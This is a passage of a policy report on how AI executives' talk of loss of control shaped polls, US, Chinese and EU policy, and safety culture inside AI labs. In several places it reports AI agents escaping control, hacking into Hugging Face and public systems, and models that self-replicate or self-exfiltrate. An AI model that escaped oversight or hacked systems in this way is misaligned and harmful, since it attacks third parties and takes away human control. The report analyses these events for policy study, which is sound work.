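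Distrust helps listeners less when a speaker leaves something out, because they can discount a claim about medicine but have nothing to discount if the speaker never mentions control. The poll also asked about AI leaders as a group, and the audience at Alibaba Cloud's conference probably trusts Wu much more than the average American trusts the head of an AI company.

### China, Japan, India and Europe

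In a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Wu's speeches are among the most optimistic by the head of any large company, but the survey does not show whether Chinese executives' optimism has influenced the public.

The pitch for superintelligence cannot have caused this optimism, because the optimism came first. Ipsos had already recorded it at 78% in China and 35% in the United States in results published in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed and more than three years before Wu's first keynote on superintelligence. Executives had praised practical uses of AI before then, though, and people may have believed them.

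Economic growth is one alternative explanation. People whose incomes rose as new technology arrived have some reason to welcome more of it. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies.

People may also worry less about AI's dangers if they trust their government to deal with them. Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that 89% of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. Pew did not survey China, so its results cannot be used to test this explanation there.

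Chinese media operate under state control, so alarming stories about AI may reach fewer people or reach them in a milder form. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government has made a national priority. Ipsos conducts its surveys online, and it says its respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such people are likely to gain the most from AI, so a survey that reached more farmers and factory workers might find less enthusiasm.

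None of these explanations covers every country. South Korea is rich, democratic and has a free press, yet only 16% of adults there told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of the 25 countries. In Italy the share was 50%, the same as in the United States, although no Italian executive has been as prominent as Altman in promising superintelligence or warning about it. Statements by American executives do reach Italy, however.

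Japan is another awkward case for the idea that the public copies its executives. Son has promised superintelligence for years, but Japanese respondents have been much less enthusiastic than Chinese ones in Ipsos's surveys. They have also been among the least nervous. In the United States, an Ipsos poll from early 2026 found that AI products made 63% of adults nervous, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*

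Public opinion can also influence how executives talk about AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality*, which combines interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts, treats frames as circulating between professionals, journalists and the public. An executive has less need to reassure an audience that already likes AI, so Chinese public optimism may help to explain Wu's tone, rather than result from it.

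These international questions are about AI products, trust or AI in daily life, not whether people could lose control of superintelligence. A person can like a translation app and still fear a system that is smarter than everyone, so the Chinese figures don't show how many people in China worry about losing control.

### What a panel survey would add

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology. As in the United States, the warnings came soon after OpenAI's agents escaped and more capable models were released. A poll taken afterwards measures the combined effect of all three. Most polls also interview different people each time, so they can't show who changed their minds.

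A panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly. Suppose researchers survey a panel before and after a major speech and ask in the second round who heard it. Concern about loss of control rises from 40% to 46% among those who heard it and from 40% to 44% among those who did not. Other news probably explains four points of the rise in each group, which leaves two points for the speech. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. People who choose to listen to a speech about superintelligence may also follow other AI news. The rest may read about the speech the next day.

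Researchers could avoid part of this problem by inviting a randomly chosen half of the panel to watch and paying them a little for it. Say 45% of the invited half watch and 5% of the other half do. If the invited half ends up two points more concerned, the estimated effect on people who watched because of the invitation is

2 ÷ (0.45 − 0.05) = 5 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the invitation changes opinions only by getting people to watch. It also needs some 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference when about half of people are concerned. Knowing everyone's earlier answers would reduce that number, because researchers could adjust for how concerned each person was to begin with. If the earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, about 5,000 people in each group would be enough.

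The survey should ask separately about misuse, lost jobs and loss of control, since Quinnipiac's respondents clearly distinguish between AI agents and people who use AI to do harm. AP-NORC already draws its samples from a standing panel, so interviewing the same people again is practical. Researchers could schedule the first round of interviews for the week before Alibaba's annual conference, because the company announces the date in advance. They could not have planned this for Jakub Pachocki's essay.

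## Lawmakers and regulators: what leaders' words did and did not change

Legislators hear from AI companies far more often than most voters do, so what executives leave out could affect legislators more than it affects public opinion. Yet governments do not always neglect loss of control when executives omit it. China's leader spoke publicly about the danger in a year when the head of Alibaba was promising benefits, and the European Union included it in its guidance for developers although Arthur Mensch of Mistral dismissed the idea of AGI. Executives may still affect how urgent the danger seems to officials and which remedies officials consider, but the evidence on that is more mixed.

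### Agenda-setting and lobbying

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems officials spend time on, rather than what they decide about them. A committee can hold only so many hearings in a year, so a problem nobody brings to it may never lead to a law. A company can put a subject on the agenda, keep it off, or describe it so that some remedies seem natural and others absurd. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, takes an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and its spread eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. When a farm workers' organisation sued, many people saw the critics as enemies of progress, and the harm to workers got less attention than it deserved.

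A closer precedent comes from privacy law. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who looked at more than fifteen Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. In every one, technology executives presented privacy as users' choice about what to disclose. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy, often drew on the industry's practices in its guidance. The agency might have reached that view anyway, but the case shows how a narrow definition can pass from executives to a regulator without anyone lying.

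Much lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who had watched it. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous 40-to-60-minute interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews were about "regulatory capture", which Wei and colleagues define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest.

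Agenda-setting came up as an important channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of information (9). Most interviewees feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, although critics often accuse AI executives of this when they ask for licensing. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

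These numbers measure opinion among a small group whom Wei and colleagues found partly through personal referrals. The interviewer also showed interviewees a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The examples interviewees gave are more informative. One researcher said that a heavy focus on text and image generation lets police and military uses go unnoticed, which is agenda-setting by omission. Others described companies telling officials that regulation would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China. An official who accepts that argument may see any limit on the speed of development as a danger, even one meant to keep AI under control.

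The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In the European Union, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the Commission registered in 2023 were with industry. Lobbying records don't show what anyone said about loss of control in those meetings. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a chief executive's speech may not reflect what the company tells officials.

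### Altman's two testimonies

Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 and again in May 2025, which allows a rough comparison. In 2023 he asked the government to regulate his own company. He proposed that it consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", with testing before release, and suggested looking at international oversight bodies (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*).

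The written testimony is much less explicit about why licensing might be needed. It describes tutors, tools for blind people and a landscaper with dyslexia who won a $260,000 contract with help from an AI email tool. It also covers privacy, children's safety, disinformation and jobs at some length. Its closest reference to loss of control is a sentence about outside experts testing whether GPT-4 could carry out "certain autonomous actions". Altman was more direct in person. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* reports that he mostly avoided specifics when senators asked for his worst fear, but later proposed an agency that would block models able to "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning to copy themselves and escape.

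Some lawmakers took up the idea of licensing. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework that included a licensing body. Their subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach, who analysed the hearings, found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used their accounts of AI to make some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. Leach regards AGI itself largely as hype and is not complaining that the senators heard too little about superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell both warned the subcommittee about losing control of AI in July 2023.

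Congress passed no licensing law, although an executive had warned of a danger and asked for a strong remedy, and influential senators from both parties had agreed with him. A lack of warning therefore doesn't explain why the law didn't pass.

By 2025 the request had changed. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the Senate Commerce Committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term. He wrote that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the country needed far more of it. He said that AGI had to be safe and would create "new risk areas", but he named none of them and moved directly to OpenAI's testing and transparency. The only danger he described was that an authoritarian version of AI might prevail over an American one. The testimony is level 1 on the scale for leaders' speeches.

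His answers were also less friendly to regulation. Fortune (2025) reported that he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American companies down. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described a notable shift by Altman and some other industry leaders, who now urged a hands-off approach. In the committee's record, *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Maria Cantwell asked four executives whether they needed NIST, the government's standards institute, to support standards for AI. Three said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier, his written testimony had praised the institute's work on managing AI risk.

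Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. The bill covered loss of control, among other dangers, although Altman had barely mentioned it at the hearing.

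Altman's words may not explain the friendlier mood of 2025, when Fortune found the senators largely deferential. Since 2023, voters had replaced the president and the Senate majority, and a different committee was holding the hearing. That committee had named it "Winning the AI Race" before Altman spoke, so he may have been adapting to an agenda that politicians had already set.

### Washington in autumn 2026

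Congress was working on rules for advanced AI before the executives' warnings of September 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The bill that followed, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

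| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Roll Call reports on Trahan and Obernolte's draft |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 6–12 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and then Amodei and Altman issue warnings |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a "hoax" |
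| 15–16 September | Members of both parties press congressional leaders to act |
| Late September | Trump meets AI executives and announces a voluntary safety pact |
| 4 October | Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 16 October | The force, starting work, tells companies to report incidents |
| Early December | Congress has three major proposals before it |

The warnings did not make Trump more receptive at first. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that Trump, who had met Altman the week before, attacked the executives' business sense and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Executives also disagreed with each other, so Trump could choose which of them to believe. He phoned Jensen Huang of Nvidia during a podcast recording the same day, and the two agreed that people were too alarmed.

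Within three weeks Trump was creating institutions to deal with the subject. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Huang among the executives at the late September meeting. Trump announced the new task force the following week, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that by mid-October the force was telling companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force later gave developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

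The meeting may have changed Trump's mind, but his administration had never been as relaxed as his posts suggested. It had already temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. He also did not become an advocate of regulation, since the safety pact was voluntary and came with support for more data centres.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to the warnings on different grounds. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership", he said (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). When an interviewer pointed out that the executives wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

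The reply is a fair criticism of a company that asks for rules while racing ahead, but it is unfair to say the leaders offered no solutions. Amodei and Altman had proposed slowing down together, and Altman had asked the government to help with international coordination. One company can slow down alone, but it can't make its rivals do the same, and chatbot subscribers had just sued over the leaders' apparent agreement. Bessent was working on a remedy himself, and he took more interest in loss of control than his remarks about alarmism suggested. He had discussed rogue AI agents with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in September, and the United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents.

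### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
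| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Compliance with federal safety standards |
| Direct limits on the pace of AI progress | No | No | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with loss of control. A government centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban AI research and development that runs without people. Companies would also be liable when their models harmed third parties by doing something unintended. But most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, and Maloy was its only Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues, who plainly favour strong rules, call the delay the act's biggest problem.

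Schiff's MONITOR Act includes licensing, which Altman had suggested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. Lawmakers can evidently take up a leader's idea years after the leader stops promoting it, though licensing is an old idea in regulation and Schiff may not have got it from Altman.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the June draft would have overridden them for three years. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable, and it is probably the clearest change in Congress over those six months.

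### Incidents, warnings and voters

Hawley and Blumenthal, two of the members of Congress who acted in September, demanded a vote on their 2025 bill in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that swarms of rogue agents hacking into public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". They cited these incidents as their evidence and showed no sign of deferring to executives.

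The timing suggests that warnings mattered too. Solender reports several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out. He also says the warnings revived older proposals, including a bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" that a person could operate. Members of both parties called on House leaders on 16 September to act at once, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The hacking had been public since July, so it cannot by itself explain why so much happened in one week of September. However, Congress is away from Washington for most of August, which would have delayed a response to the hacking whatever executives said.

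The effect of the warnings is also hard to separate from the effect of the incidents, because the incidents partly prompted the warnings. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face and predicted that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. A legislator who read it learned about the attack and Amodei's alarm at the same time.

Voters gave politicians another reason to act. Midterm elections were less than two months away, and polls already showed that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In December Moran argued that Republicans should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards, while Trahan told Democrats that they could not wait until the 2028 election to provide them. Both appealed to their parties' interest in winning, which suggests that executives' opinions were not what counted in Congress.

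Attention still did not produce a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Agenda-setting includes deciding what comes to a vote, and Johnson had far more power over that than any chief executive.

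### China

Governments don't always neglect the risks that executives leave out. In China, Eddie Wu's pitch for superintelligence was mostly about benefits, and few other company heads discussed loss of control. But Xi Jinping raised the danger himself at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints.

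A Chinese demand for "controllable" AI may have nothing to do with misalignment. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford-published collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies explains that "controllability" (可控) has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But she takes Xi's phrase "loss of control" (失控) to refer to AI systems misbehaving, and knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it specifically to AI.

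Arcesati doubts that Chinese leaders share international safety researchers' worries about alignment. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal seemed to define human control more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgement and power. This definition is close to what this report calls coexistence. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which Arcesati reads as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves.

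Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group offers an explanation that does not involve company leaders. When Chinese models were well behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, China has more reason to take the risk seriously and to show foreign governments that it does. Lu isn't sure whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. China's requirements for the underlying models were still modest, though Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected stricter testing before release.

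Near the start of his speech Xi asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" Wu had asked almost the same question in Hangzhou ten months earlier and answered it with optimism. There is no reason to think Xi got it from Wu. If anything, influence in China runs the other way, since Samm Sacks of New America describes officials at the conference giving policy signals that companies then interpret. But when Wu spoke again two months after Xi, published accounts still did not mention him saying anything about control. After Xi's speech he could hardly have thought the subject politically forbidden, so fear of the state is an even weaker explanation for this omission than for the earlier ones.

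China is a strong counterexample to the general claim but a poor basis for conclusions about Washington, because American senators depend partly on executives' testimony to learn about AI and Xi does not.

### The European Union

European officials have gone further than American or Chinese ones in writing loss of control into guidance for companies. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes guidance for developers of the most advanced models. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible sources. Companies that sign agree to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. Signing is voluntary, and each company proposes its own threshold, but the code is a recognised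 way of showing compliance with the EU's binding AI Act.

This happened even though some executives wanted less regulation. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that Mistral, whose chief executive had dismissed AGI, lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act with help from a former senior French official. Scientists could influence the code more directly. Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio chaired one of its working groups, and they regard such appointments as a sign that speculation about catastrophe has too much influence on policy. Critics and supporters of that influence agree that the rules came to include catastrophic risk.

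Company leaders' words probably helped as well. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of a statement published that May on the risk of extinction from AI. Both scientists and company heads had signed it, and her speech doesn't show whose signatures impressed her.

### Did warnings win companies weaker rules?

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decision-making, thinks the executives' warnings have been too effective. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies use a new tactic, talking up future catastrophes so that present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes,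 look small and only the companies seem able to manage the technology.

His evidence is mainly the order of events in Europe. Politicians were negotiating the AI Act when Musk and others called for a pause in March 2023, and none of the executives who signed the call went on to pause. In September von der Leyen spoke of extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

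The evidence does not support parts of this sequence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the March letter, so its failure is weak evidence about their strategy. OpenAI had already lobbied against strict treatment of its general-purpose systems in 2022, before any of these warnings. The act that negotiators agreed on in December 2023 included duties for general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal had lacked, and it kept rules against present harms, such as discrimination by hiring software. The Commission's best-known attempt to weaken the act, a package that would delay many of those rules, came in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The Commission justified it by the need for simpler rules and a more competitive economy.

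American officials knew of the idea that superintelligence could threaten humanity years before the executives' campaign, and chose not to act on it. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave people extinct or without control of their destiny. It advised that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. The report is at odds with another of Kayser-Bril's claims, that older official documents, such as one from the US government in 2016, never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.

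The argument is stronger on trust. Officials may consult a company that seems frank about danger when they write the rules, and von der Leyen's praise for voluntary commitments fits this well. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had a similar concern about companies' own safety policies, which can become the model for regulation. Dates can't show whether this happened, because the benefit to the companies would be that officials never proposed certain rules.

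### What the order of events can show

Two senators had a bill on catastrophic risk in Congress a year before the September 2026 warnings. The warnings therefore did not put the issue on Congress's agenda, and Altman's change of tone in 2025 can't have kept it off.

Dates are much less useful for showing the effect of an omission. Nobody can observe how Congress would have behaved in 2025 if Altman had repeated his warning about models that copy themselves and escape. Senators might have held a hearing on it, or they might have kept talking about China. The nearest thing to evidence is the record of 2023, which suggests that they would have listened with interest but passed no legislation.

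Researchers could learn more from the questions members of Congress ask, because hearing transcripts are public and dated. They could count the questions about loss of control in every AI hearing since 2023, separately from those about misuse, and compare hearings in which witnesses raised loss of control in their written testimony with hearings in which they did not. Committees choose their witnesses, so the comparison would have to account for what each member had asked before. If members who had never asked about loss of control began to do so only after an executive raised it, that would be evidence that executives' silence matters.

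## Employees and safety culture inside AI companies

Most voters and legislators know AI companies mainly through what executives tell them. Employees can also see what managers do, such as whether they delay a release when a safety test goes badly. Research in factories and hospitals suggests that staff judge how much safety matters mainly from such decisions. That may be why the best-known protests by AI employees came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders have discussed loss of control more than most.

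### Evidence from factories and hospitals

Safety culture is an organisation's shared sense of how much safety counts against speed and whether people can raise concerns without penalty. Researchers often measure part of it, called "safety climate", by asking workers how important safety seems to be where they work. The psychologist Dov Zohar developed an early questionnaire for this in *Safety Climate in Industrial Organizations* (1980) and gave it to workers at 20 Israeli companies. Workers at the same company tended to agree, and safety inspectors rated safety programmes as more effective at companies with higher scores. Workers' view of management's attitude to safety was one of the two most important factors.

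Zohar later argued that workers learn their employer's real priorities when safety conflicts with another goal. Suppose a factory director says safety comes first, but a supervisor who is behind schedule tells workers to leave the guard off a machine. If the supervisor then gets a bonus for meeting the target, the workers learn that output comes first.

In a 2000 study, Zohar compared 53 work groups in one manufacturing company. Groups with a poorer safety climate had more minor injuries over the next five months. All the groups had the same directors, so the directors' speeches could not explain the differences between them.

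*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Jeremy Beus and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier studies and found that organisations with a better safety climate had modestly fewer injuries later. The correlation was −0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. The correlation between earlier injuries and later climate was slightly stronger, at −0.29, so accidents probably also make workers think less of their managers. OpenAI's employees could likewise have come to think less of their managers after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whatever its leaders were saying in public.

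Counts of reported problems can be misleading. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn from mistakes, expected the better-led units to make fewer medication errors. They had more errors on record, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. A research assistant who had not seen the recorded error rates visited the units, and those he judged more open tended to have higher rates. The sample was small, but Edmondson's idea of "psychological safety", the belief that people can speak up without being punished or humiliated, became central to later research.

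These studies examined different things about leaders, and none tested a chief executive's speeches to the public:

| Research | What it examined | Words or actions |
|---|---|---|
| Zohar (1980) | Workers' view of management's attitude to safety | Both, not separated |
| Beus and colleagues (2010) | Workers' view of managers' commitment, among other things | Both, not separated |
| Zohar (2002), an experiment | How often supervisors talked with workers about safety | Words, from the person who assigns the work |
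| Hannes Leroy and colleagues (2012) | Whether head nurses acted on what they said about safety | The match between the two |
| Edmondson (1996) | How unit managers treated people who made mistakes | Mostly actions |

Zohar's experiment is the best evidence that what leaders say can affect safety. Some supervisors received weekly feedback on how often they discussed safety with their workers. Minor injuries fell in their groups but not in the comparison groups. But a supervisor who asks about safety every day also shows workers what he will check, which a keynote speaker can't do.

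Leroy and colleagues' study of 54 nursing teams is probably the most relevant to AI companies. Where nurses thought the head nurse's actions matched her words, the team gave safety a higher priority and felt freer to speak up. If AI staff react the same way, a leader who warns about loss of control could gain their trust by acting on the warning, or lose it by carrying on as before. The comparison is limited, though, because factory workers see minor accidents often enough to learn whether precautions work, whereas nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligent system.

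### OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The company warned of human extinction and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

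This closely resembles Zohar's factory example. OpenAI had been candid about the danger, but Leike judged its priorities by what his team received. Press reports that month, citing unnamed people, said the team never got its promised share.

Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI had already dissolved the team. Later that month it set up a Safety and Security Committee, co-led by Altman, to advise on safety decisions for all its projects (Fortune, 2024). Altman would therefore have been helping to check his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and OpenAI made it an independent board committee.

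More staff left OpenAI over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there and a critic of the company, estimated that about half of its safety staff had gone by August, though he couldn't say why each of them had left (Fortune, 2024). Some, including Leike and the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, moved to Anthropic, another AI company.

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and that this had a "chilling effect". OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If he was right, a company that wants to sound optimistic in public may make it harder for its researchers to describe the danger. But this is one former employee's account, and companies can have other reasons to hold back research, such as protecting commercial secrets.

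### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed dangers ranging from greater inequality to loss of control. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts.

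About half of the signers did not give their names. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports the signers' complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking outside their companies. Weeks earlier, journalists had revealed that employees who left OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

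OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous hotline. The signers evidently did not think internal channels were enough. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. California later passed a law, in force since January 2026, that protects some staff of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so it may not help an engineer on another team. It also does not protect someone who posts a warning on social media.

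### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

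Coxon's complaint was mainly about competition. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He expected it might, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Someone could therefore accept everything Coxon wrote and still think Anthropic took safety more seriously than its competitors did. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

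Coxon also wrote that executives "express fear privately" and choose milder words when they talk to journalists, as quoted in paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). If true, this is evidence against the idea that the executives he had in mind leave out loss of control because they sincerely don't believe in the risk. But Coxon did not name them, and he had worked only at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his claim can't explain what Mark Zuckerberg or Eddie Wu left out.

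Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. His personal estimate of the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was more than 10%, and he wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Many people took his post as either a communications blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear weeks before it sold shares, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

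According to the blogger paddo, Anthropic's official statement said the company had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Dario Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow down, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The blogger objects that Amodei agreed with Coxon only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training. The difference is important, but slowing down would still be a real change if Anthropic did it.

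Hubinger evidently felt able to agree with a departing critic under his own name, and at least two other Anthropic employees also backed Coxon publicly. That is some evidence that people there can speak up, though it is weaker evidence about junior staff, who are easier to replace than the head of a research team. But Coxon still did not trust his employer to act responsibly, even after hearing it acknowledge the danger.

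Coxon kept speaking after he left Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that he was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. By then another dispute had begun at OpenAI.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

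OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

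The three gave different accounts of what they had heard from the company:

| Researcher | Reason the company gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | The company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked |
| Balesni | Not stated in the press accounts | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and thinks OpenAI put its near-term interests before safety |

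In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. They also wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", which implies that OpenAI had previously let staff disagree openly.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a rule and a company can enforce it more strictly against someone whose work is inconvenient. Companies also have legitimate reasons to protect information about their models, and employment law and privacy may limit what they can say about a dismissed employee.

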